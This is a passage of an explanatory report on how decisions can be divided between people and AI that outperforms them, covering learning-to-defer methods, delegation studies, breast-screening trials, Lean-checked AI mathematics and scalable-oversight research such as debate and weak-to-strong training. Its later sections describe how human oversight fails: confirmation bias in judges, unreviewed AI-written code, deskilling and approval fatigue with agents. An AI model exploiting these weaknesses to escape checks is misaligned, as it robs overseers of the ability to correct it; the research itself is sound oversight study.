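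Ranji's example is a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, published in Nature Medicine. AI decision support improved clinicians' written diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it doesn't show how AI alone would have done. It weakens the first step of the essay's argument, because better scores may not mean better care, but it doesn't support the view that adding a doctor to the AI helps. Ranji's objection applies equally to the trials in which doctors with AI scored well.

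The cardiologist Eric Topol likewise called the essay's claim unproven, because the studies were not of real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that real-world studies are scarce, and attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. Research on mammography screening is further ahead and includes trials in real patients that test different ways to divide the reading of scans between doctors and AI. For general diagnosis, Microsoft's researchers plan to test the orchestrator on triage in the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess, where the doctors working alongside it will be able to look at the patient.

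## How can decisions be divided when the AI is stronger?

A tax office whose program outperforms its auditors has options between letting the auditors overrule any verdict and removing them entirely. It can leave some returns to the program and others to the auditors, or divide the work on each return. These arrangements differ in what information the program and the auditors each get and in who decides, so they fail in different ways.

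| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who decides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The AI sees every case, people see none | The AI | Nobody catches its mistakes or adds facts it lacks |
| Deferral of selected cases | The AI sees every case, people see those it passes on | The AI on most cases, a person on the rest | The AI is confidently wrong, or people are no better on the cases they get |
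| Independent judgments combined by formula | Both see every case but not each other's answer | The formula | People must judge every case, and both sides may make the same mistakes |
| Separate sub-tasks | Each sees what it needs for its own part | Whoever does the last part | An early mistake carries through to the end |
| Goals and limits | The AI sees the details, people see results | The AI, within limits that people set | The goals leave something out, or nobody notices a breach |

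### Sending the hard cases to a person

Suppose 1,000 tax returns fall into three bands of difficulty.

| Band | Returns | Program's accuracy | Auditors' accuracy | Program right | Auditors right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 600 | 99% | 85% | 594 | 510 |
| Middling | 300 | 90% | 82% | 270 | 246 |
| Hard | 100 | 60% | 75% | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 924 | 831 |

The program is much better overall, but the auditors are better on the hard band. If the program decides the first two bands and sends the hard returns to the auditors, the office gets 594 + 270 + 75 = 939 returns right. This division of work is an example of complementarity, and it leaves the auditors only 100 returns to read instead of 1,000.

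All of the gain comes from the auditors' 15-point lead on the hard band. If they were right on only 60% of those returns, deferring to them would gain nothing, and at 55% the total would fall to 919. Their accuracy could easily be that low, since what makes a return hard for the program may also make it hard for a person.

Deferring too much also lowers the total, which would drop to 915 if the program passed on the middling returns as well. The program also has to recognise the hard returns. If it sent 60 hard returns and 50 middling ones to the auditors by mistake, they would gain 9 and lose 4, for a total of 929. In the tests with language models described earlier, the AI's confidence was often too unreliable to identify the right cases to pass on.

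### Training an AI to defer

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied models that answer when they are confident enough and otherwise pass. This approach, called rejection learning, gives every pass the same penalty. That amounts to assuming that whoever receives the passed cases is equally good at all of them.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces rejection learning's fixed penalty for passing on a case with one based on the person's own errors, and calls this learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

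Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a practical way to train a system to defer to a person on tasks with many possible answers. For each past case, the training data contain the facts available to the model, the correct answer and the person's decision. Even if the person had information that the model never sees, the model can learn which kinds of case the person tends to get right.

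The aim is to minimise the mistakes of the whole system:

system errors = kept cases the model gets wrong + deferred cases the person gets wrong

Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rule is to defer a case when, given what the model can see,

P(person is right) ≥ P(model's best answer is right)

It is hard to train a model directly on a count of errors, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count the same and occasionally makes it jump. They therefore use a smoother substitute that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides 100% among all the options, and the training penalty for each case is

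−log(share given to the correct answer) − *w* × log(share given to deferring)

where *w* is 1 if the person was right on that case and 0 if she was wrong. When she was wrong, training only pushes the model towards the correct answer. When she was right, it also rewards deferring.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the shares end up proportional to each option's chance of being right. Suppose a return has a 60% chance of being faulty and a 40% chance of being sound, and the auditor has a 75% chance of judging it correctly. Dividing each figure by their total of 175% gives shares of 34% for "faulty", 23% for "sound" and 43% for deferring. Deferring has the largest share, so the return goes to the auditor.

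The guarantee is weaker for a model with limited flexibility. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reports that this kind of training can fail to find a perfect division of cases even when the model is capable of one. The paper also describes later methods that choose among several experts, so an office could send farm returns to one auditor and company returns to another.

Early experiments with the method are encouraging, but they don't show much about people because the researchers simulated the human decisions. In one test by Madras and colleagues, the simulated decision-maker had extra information but was unreliable for some groups, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still outperformed both. They deferred to the decision-maker more often for groups where it was reliable and less often for the others.

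Mozannar and Sontag used more realistic human answers. For each of thousands of small photographs, they drew an answer from those given by 50 volunteers or paid workers. A typical person was right 95.2% of the time. The trained system classified about half of the photographs itself, getting 99.2% of those right, and left the rest to the person, for a combined score of 96.3%. A simpler method, which trained the model without regard to the person and then compared the model's estimated confidence with the person's, scored 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

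A division that improves accuracy can still be unfair. Mozannar and Sontag also tested systems for flagging offensive tweets, and measured how much more often each wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model and 3 for a simulated fair reviewer. When the simpler method divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 45 points. An office would therefore need to check the combined system's error rates for different groups of taxpayers, even if it had already checked the program and the auditors separately.

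These methods also assume that people will judge the cases they receive as accurately as they judged past cases. An auditor who used to see a mixture of returns may behave differently when all of them are doubtful. She might take more care, or assume they are probably fraudulent because the program sent them.

### Should people delegate to the AI, or the AI to people?

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested delegation in both directions on 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels. The AI, an image classifier, labelled 77 correctly. The researchers assigned 449 online workers to label every photograph alone, to choose which ones to hand to the AI, or to provide answers for an AI that could hand photographs to them.

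| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |

The AI passed a photograph to its human partner whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Almost all of the 146 pairs did better than the AI alone, and only 3 did worse. A perfect division would have scored about 90%, so this simple rule achieved most of the possible gain.

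People were willing to use the AI, but they delegated badly. Their choices followed a sensible pattern on relatively easy photographs, but on difficult ones they were unrelated to how difficult the photograph was. In a second experiment with 453 people, the researchers explained a good strategy to some and enforced it for others by automatically delegating any photograph the person wasn't fully certain about. Enforcement raised accuracy by 2.7 points, but people were still only as accurate as the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues attribute the poor delegation to a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people didn't know well enough what they knew.

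The 87% may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. This AI's confidence was unusually informative, averaging 76.9% against an actual accuracy of 77%. The AI also led people by only five points, which left them plenty to correct. The researchers worked out the AI's delegation afterwards, using answers from people who had judged all 100 photographs, so nobody was actually assigned work by the AI. *Task delegation from AI to humans*, based on interviews and a review of other research, argues that being assigned work by an AI creates tensions that the usual ways of managing employees don't resolve.

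People may delegate better if they set a policy in advance than if they choose case by case. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 online workers played the role of moderators of a discussion site. They searched for keywords, looked at how an AI had classified the comments containing them, and chose the keywords for which the AI seemed reliable. The system would then report a comment only if it contained a chosen keyword and the AI classified it as toxic.

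These rules raised the AI's precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. The combination was more precise than either the AI or keyword rules alone when the AI had been trained on comments from the same site. If the AI had been trained on a different source, people's rules still improved its precision, but not enough to beat keyword rules alone.

The participants may have succeeded because they were judging the AI's behaviour over many comments and didn't have to estimate their own ability. But the test was also easier in one respect, because precision doesn't count the toxic comments a system misses, so narrow rules can score well even if they miss many. Lai and colleagues argue that busy volunteer moderators care more about false alarms, and recall that one group asked them to switch off an earlier version of the AI because it raised too many. A tax office that cares about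 missed fraud would need to measure both false alarms and missed cases.

### Should people see the AI's prediction?

After an AI passes a case to a person, it could also show her its estimate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tests whether this helps, using the fact-checking experiment that Moehring described to Krass. Participants judged whether statements were true or false and could search the internet. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

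The method depends on one measurement: how often people are right when they see that the AI puts the chance of a statement being true at *x*. Call this *V*(*x*). If the AI's probabilities are accurate, following it would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the decision when

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, and people who see this figure are right 88% of the time. Automating that decision would be better. If the AI gives another statement a 55% chance and people who see that figure are right 70% of the time, a person should decide.

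In the first stage, each participant judged 30 statements with the AI's estimates. The researchers used these judgments to calculate *V* and predict how different arrangements would perform. In the second stage, each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The registered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), specified 2,000 people for this stage. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

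The best arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its estimates. In this arrangement, hiding the estimates made no detectable difference. When people had to decide every statement, they did significantly better if they could see the AI's estimates, and three broad labels such as "likely true" worked about as well as exact figures.

This makes sense because the AI's estimates are most useful when they are close to 0% or 100%. When people decide every case, they benefit from seeing those estimates, though they don't follow them enough. Once the system has automated the cases where the AI is confident, people learn little from the remaining estimates, which are nearer 50%.

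Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal formula for combining the AI's estimates with people's would do about as well as the study's best arrangement. So on this task, an office would gain almost nothing by having people judge every case independently, which takes far more work than judging only the uncertain ones.

The radiologist study described earlier similarly concludes that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, the best system gives most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI (2023 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). Both results apply when people use predictions poorly.

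A better AI may make dividing decisions pointless. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best system would still send people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements. But that system would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Amin and colleagues predict roughly this result for an improving AI whose knowledge overlaps with people's.

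The researchers did not test GPT-5.6 Sol with people. Their estimate assumes that people would be as accurate on statements where the new model has low confidence as they were on those where GPT-4o had low confidence. If the new model's low-confidence statements are also harder for people, the gain would be even smaller. But the participants were members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might produce a larger gain.

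### A working division in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a division of labour on real patients. Two radiologists there normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support.

In the AI group, a commercial program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk scans the program also marked suspicious areas. The AI decided how many radiologists read each scan, but the radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

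Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported the workload and the cancers found. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
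| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Interval cancers are a better test, since they include tumours that screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial showed, as it had set out to, that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

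This is strong evidence that AI can replace much of the second reading without making screening less safe. It doesn't show that radiologists improve on the AI, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of showing radiologists the AI's marks. Since someone still reads every scan, this design can't cut readings by much more than half. Going further would mean letting the AI clear the lowest-risk scans by itself, which MASAI didn't test.

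When it is best to use AI may depend on the patient. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites research by Dai and Singh that favours using AI to screen low-risk patients before they see a specialist, and to give a second opinion on high-risk patients after the specialist has seen them. For some patients in between, the research found that it was better not to use AI. Afroogh and colleagues build a general scheme from such results, in which AI acts alone on simple, low-risk tasks and criticises people's decisions on complex, high-risk ones. Risk is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show who makes fewer serious mistakes, so a hospital would still need to measure that.

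### Giving each side a different part of the job

In MASAI, the AI and the radiologists both looked for cancer in the same scans. Another option is to give the AI and people separate sub-tasks, so that neither repeats the other's work. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* recommends this "divide and conquer" approach, but researchers have rarely tested it.

The emergency-room study of o1 resembled this arrangement, since the model listed diagnoses using information that nurses and doctors had collected. Suppose a doctor obtains the facts needed for a diagnosis in 90% of cases, and an AI is right 95% of the time with those facts and always wrong without them. Together they are right in 85.5% of cases. Raising the AI's accuracy to 99% would add less than four percentage points, while a doctor who obtained the facts in 98% of cases would add more than seven. Even when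 the AI is far better at diagnosis, the result can depend mostly on how often the doctor obtains the facts.

Dividing a decision between a person and an AI gives the person a useful job that doesn't require her to outperform the AI at its part. It works less well when the parts are hard to separate. A doctor chooses her next question partly by thinking about possible diagnoses, so an AI that makes the diagnosis may need to choose the questions too.

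### When a less accurate AI is the better partner

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible by itself, but its accuracy is wasted on any cases that a person will handle.

Suppose an office receives 700 salary returns and 300 farm returns, and its auditors are right on 90% of the farm returns. It can buy one of two programs:

| | Salary returns right | Farm returns right | Program alone | With auditors deciding farm returns |
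|---|---|---|---|---|
| General program | 644 (92%) | 264 (88%) | 908 | 914 |
| Specialised program | 672 (96%) | 210 (70%) | 882 | 942 |

The specialised program is worse alone but much better when combined with a person. Mozannar and Sontag simulated this with a very simple model that could not learn two groups of cases at once. When they trained the model to ignore cases that the simulated expert got right, the model and expert together scored 6.4 points higher on average than when the model was trained on every case.

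This advantage depends on a trade-off between the two kinds of return. If a more capable program scored 96% on the salary returns and 95% on the farm returns, the office should use it for both. The specialised program is also a riskier purchase, because its decisions on farm returns would be poor if the auditors went on strike or the office later automated everything to save money.

Another reason is that people may stop paying attention when an AI is nearly always right. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people working with a less precise AI were more accurate overall than those working with a more precise one. In Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment, participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect was too small to outweigh the benefit of better information. An office should therefore test whether its staff have stopped checking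 the AI's answers before it chooses a less precise AI to keep them attentive.

### Effort and the right to decide

Who has formal authority may also affect how much effort an office's auditors make. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an employer who can give a decision to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants. But the employee can discover useful facts if she makes the effort, and she has less reason to do so if the AI will decide.

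Say the program is right on 86% of returns. An auditor is right 95% of the time when she investigates a return, perhaps by phoning the taxpayer, and 80% of the time when she doesn't. If she has the final say, she investigates half of her returns, so she is right on 87.5% of them overall. If the program has the final say, she investigates none, and the office is right on 86%. The office does slightly better when she decides, even though the program is more accurate than she is without an investigation. If the program improved to 90%, the office should let it decide.

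Athey and colleagues show that an employer who needs this kind of effort is more likely to give the employee authority, and may also invest less in making the AI reliable. In this argument, people get to decide because the right to decide works as a reward for finding things out, not because they judge better.

The argument depends on auditors working harder when they have the authority to decide. The office could instead pay auditors for useful facts and let the program decide using those facts, which would keep the auditors' effort while avoiding their weaker judgments. That may be difficult if nobody can measure how useful a fact was, or if the program can't take account of what a taxpayer said on the phone. The argument is based on theory rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how much effort an office would lose by taking the decision away from auditors.

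### Setting goals for AI researchers

When an AI does work that takes days and includes thousands of small decisions, people can't sensibly approve each one. They can instead choose the goal, set limits on money, time and access, and judge the results, as increasingly happens in scientific research.

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes several degrees of independence. A scientific assistant works under close human direction. An agentic system plans and carries out a series of computing tasks, such as searching the literature, writing code and analysing results. A self-driving laboratory also chooses and runs physical experiments within an area that people have defined. Adam, one of the first machines to work this way, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, selected experiments to decide between them, ran the experiments with robots and revised its conclusions.

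King thinks human scientists are still better at identifying questions that are important and not merely easy to answer. If so, people should choose the questions even where AI does most of the work of answering them. METR's staff considered none of the tests designed by AI models useful, which supports King's view, although this evidence comes from only one kind of research task.

A laboratory could test whether people choose better questions than an AI does by letting the AI choose some projects within the same budget. Reviewers would then compare the results without knowing who had chosen each project.

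## Can people oversee a system that outperforms them?

Whether people can oversee a system that outperforms them depends largely on how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes many trial divisions, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, so a person can supervise a system that is far better than she is at this task. Reviewers who compare research projects chosen by an AI with projects chosen by scientists don't need to be able to carry out the projects, but they do need to tell good results from bad ones.

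On many other tasks, checking an answer takes nearly as much skill as producing one. An auditor who can't tell real farm losses from invented ones can't check the program's verdict on them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the most favourable case for overseeing a system that outperforms people. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs. A program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results. Checking doesn't require insight into why a proof works, so the program can confirm steps that no reader could have found.

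In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The results filled 249 pages, and each came with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader who trusts Lean can accept the results without following the 249 pages, as long as she checks that the formal statements match OpenAI's claims.

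OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger and only partly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

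One day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign. The mathematician Alex Townsend thought the company should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which quotes him.

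Human experts must review the unchecked results, and they are much slower than the model. An average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Experts usually need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had the same difficulty in February when it attempted ten research problems, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that without expert review, it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the October results to be right or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs without Lean verification.

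### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what someone meant to prove. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a tax formula never produces a negative bill, but mistypes a condition, so the statement covers only incomes both above £50,000 and below £5,000. No such income exists, so the statement is true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but the proof shows nothing about anyone's bill. Mistakes of this general kind are familiar enough that *Formal Conjectures*, a public library of mathematical statements in Lean, asks contributors to report and fix "misformalisations".

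A related problem affected OpenAI's best-known result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have long wanted to know whether their solutions can break down. In September OpenAI announced a proof that they can, with a written paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found that one estimate in the written paper is stronger than the Lean estimate it cites. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

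The result may well be correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn the method can't rely on the code as verification of the proof she is reading.

People also have to judge whether a result matters and whether its assumptions are reasonable, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

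Even so, Lean leaves people much less to check. Comparing a page of definitions with a claim requires expertise, but it is far less work than checking several hundred pages of argument. Without machine checking, people have to check the whole proof themselves. In late October, OpenAI announced another major result, on the theory that underlies particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists tried to verify it.

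### When the outcome comes late or never

Most decisions can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof, but an overseer can sometimes judge them by their outcomes. For example, an overseer can compare today's weather forecast with tomorrow's weather. For other decisions, such as accepting a tax return or detaining a defendant, evidence of whether the decision was right may take years to appear, or never appear. A government that adopts one policy never sees what the alternative would have done.

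Someone overseeing a system that outperforms her has to judge its reasoning, so a convincing argument for a wrong answer can mislead her. Researchers call the search for better methods scalable oversight, because the methods should keep working as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. They use debate to try to help a weaker judge reach the right answer, and weak-to-strong training to try to get good performance from a stronger model despite its supervisor's mistakes.

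### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the first method. Two AI systems receive the same question and defend different answers. They take turns making short arguments and attacking each other's. A judge who knows less than either system then picks a winner, and training rewards that system. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A false answer may rest on an argument too long for the judge to check in full, but an honest opponent can point to the step that fails, and the judge only has to check that step.

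The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, each claimed that it showed a different digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

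*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with human judges. Language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and judges who had not read the story chose between the answers. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

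In both experiments the judge had some evidence that the debaters could not fake, since the pixels came from the real image and the software verified the quotations. Without such evidence, debate depends on the judge finding true arguments more convincing than false ones. The persuasion experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt this, since participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from false ones. But those persuaders, unlike debaters, had no opponent to expose false claims.

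Debate also gets harder to judge as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this with games between language models, rating ability with Elo scores, as in chess. For a system 400 points stronger than its original overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and about 10% in a game about spotting deliberate flaws in code. These estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Because the games are artificial, the comparison between tasks is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

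### Judges who already expect the AI to be right

Ideally, a debate judge starts with an open mind and does not know which answer the AI prefers. In practice, overseers often see the AI's answer first and know that it is usually right. This makes them vulnerable to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people under these conditions. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer alone, questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

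Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate with a single round.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People who only questioned the model | 69% |
| People who also read both arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve people's performance overall. It did help on the questions the model had got wrong, but this result came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs replicating.

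Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. They had not always caught a mistake, since the model switched to supporting the right answer in 20 of these conversations. In about 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's responses, worked out the right answer from them, or both. Some people can evidently catch errors by careful questioning, even on subjects they know little about.

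In a second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Research may fail to expose mistakes because people who expect to find support for an answer look for it and find it.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants did worse when they had longer conversations with the model. Their success may have come largely from answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question that its overseer can.

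Newer models haven't removed the problem, since people who saw Claude Sonnet's suggestions caught fewer of its mistakes in Shi and colleagues' tests.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Developers often train a model on answers, or labels, that people supply. If the model becomes better than those people, some of the labels will be wrong in ways nobody notices. The researchers asked whether the model would learn the mistakes or do better than its teachers.

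They used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

If *W* is the small model's score, *S* the score of the large model trained on its labels, and *C* the score of the large model trained on correct answers, the share of the gap recovered is

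(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

If the small model scores 60, the large model trained on its labels scores 75, and the large model trained on correct answers scores 90, the method has recovered half of the gap.

The large model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in earlier training. The teacher's labels mainly indicate which task to do, and the large model may not learn the teacher's random mistakes because it can't find a pattern in them. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4 on language tasks, ordinary training recovered about 25% of the gap. Also rewarding GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. But the basic method recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, a task closer to how developers train chatbots.

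A strong model can easily learn mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose the tax office trains a program on its auditors' past verdicts. The program may become more accurate than the auditors if they make only occasional slips, but if they consistently misread farm accounts, it will probably learn to do the same. Rewarding the program for its own confident answers could help, but it could also strengthen the program's errors.

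*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that a stronger model gains more from a weaker supervisor when the two know different things. It also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as models become more capable, which could limit the use of one AI to supervise another. How much a person can add to an AI also depends on how correlated their errors are.

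Weak-to-strong training may produce a better program, but it doesn't let the office confirm that the program is right. Burns and colleagues could measure the improvement only because they had the correct answers. When nobody has the correct answers for a task, success in similar experiments would be indirect evidence at best.

### More output than anyone can review

Even when people can check an AI's work, they may not have time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a set of code changes that colleagues normally review before the changes become part of the product.

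The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and the company had roughly reached its target.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
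| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew, about nine times as many changes went through without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

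This didn't cause an obvious fall in quality. Developers were no more likely to reverse changes, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. Perhaps the AI reviewers did the job well, or the earlier human reviews had caught little that mattered. However, He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be harder to maintain. Developers can't reverse a change because of a fault until someone notices the fault, and people were looking at less of the code.

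The company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so its experience may not be typical, but it still illustrates how oversight can shrink without anyone deciding to end it. The company set its target in completed pull requests, which reflected the increase in output but not the decline in human review.

People can still estimate how often a system makes mistakes by checking a random sample. If a share *e* of its outputs is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no mistakes is

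(1 − *e*)^*n*

If the tax program is wrong on 1% of returns, a random sample of 300 would include at least one mistake about 95% of the time, whether the office handles ten thousand returns or ten million. Sampling helps only if the auditors can recognise mistakes. It lets the office estimate how reliable the program is but leaves most errors uncaught, so it is a poor safeguard when a single mistake could be disastrous.

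### The overseer loses practice

Lisanne Bainbridge identified another difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, her 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who rarely does the work loses skill at it and is less aware of what is happening when she has to step in. The job is also hardest at that point, because something has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

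The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, comparing the three months before its introduction with the three months after.

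Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so the result suggests that even established skills can suffer when people get used to AI help.

But the study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Only 19 doctors took part. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI wasn't there. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use the AI and compare how both groups performed without it.

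Using AI doesn't always make people worse at their work. Professional Go players, for example, improved after studying it. They still had to choose every move in their own games, so they kept practising.

### Does the design of AI agents make this worse?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that the way developers design agents weakens the people meant to oversee them.

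An agent typically interrupts its user to ask for permission. After enough requests, people approve them without much attention. To judge a request properly, the user needs to know what the agent has done, what it plans to do and what could go wrong, but that information is spread across long records that appear faster than she can read them. The agent also does the work that would have kept her skills up to date.

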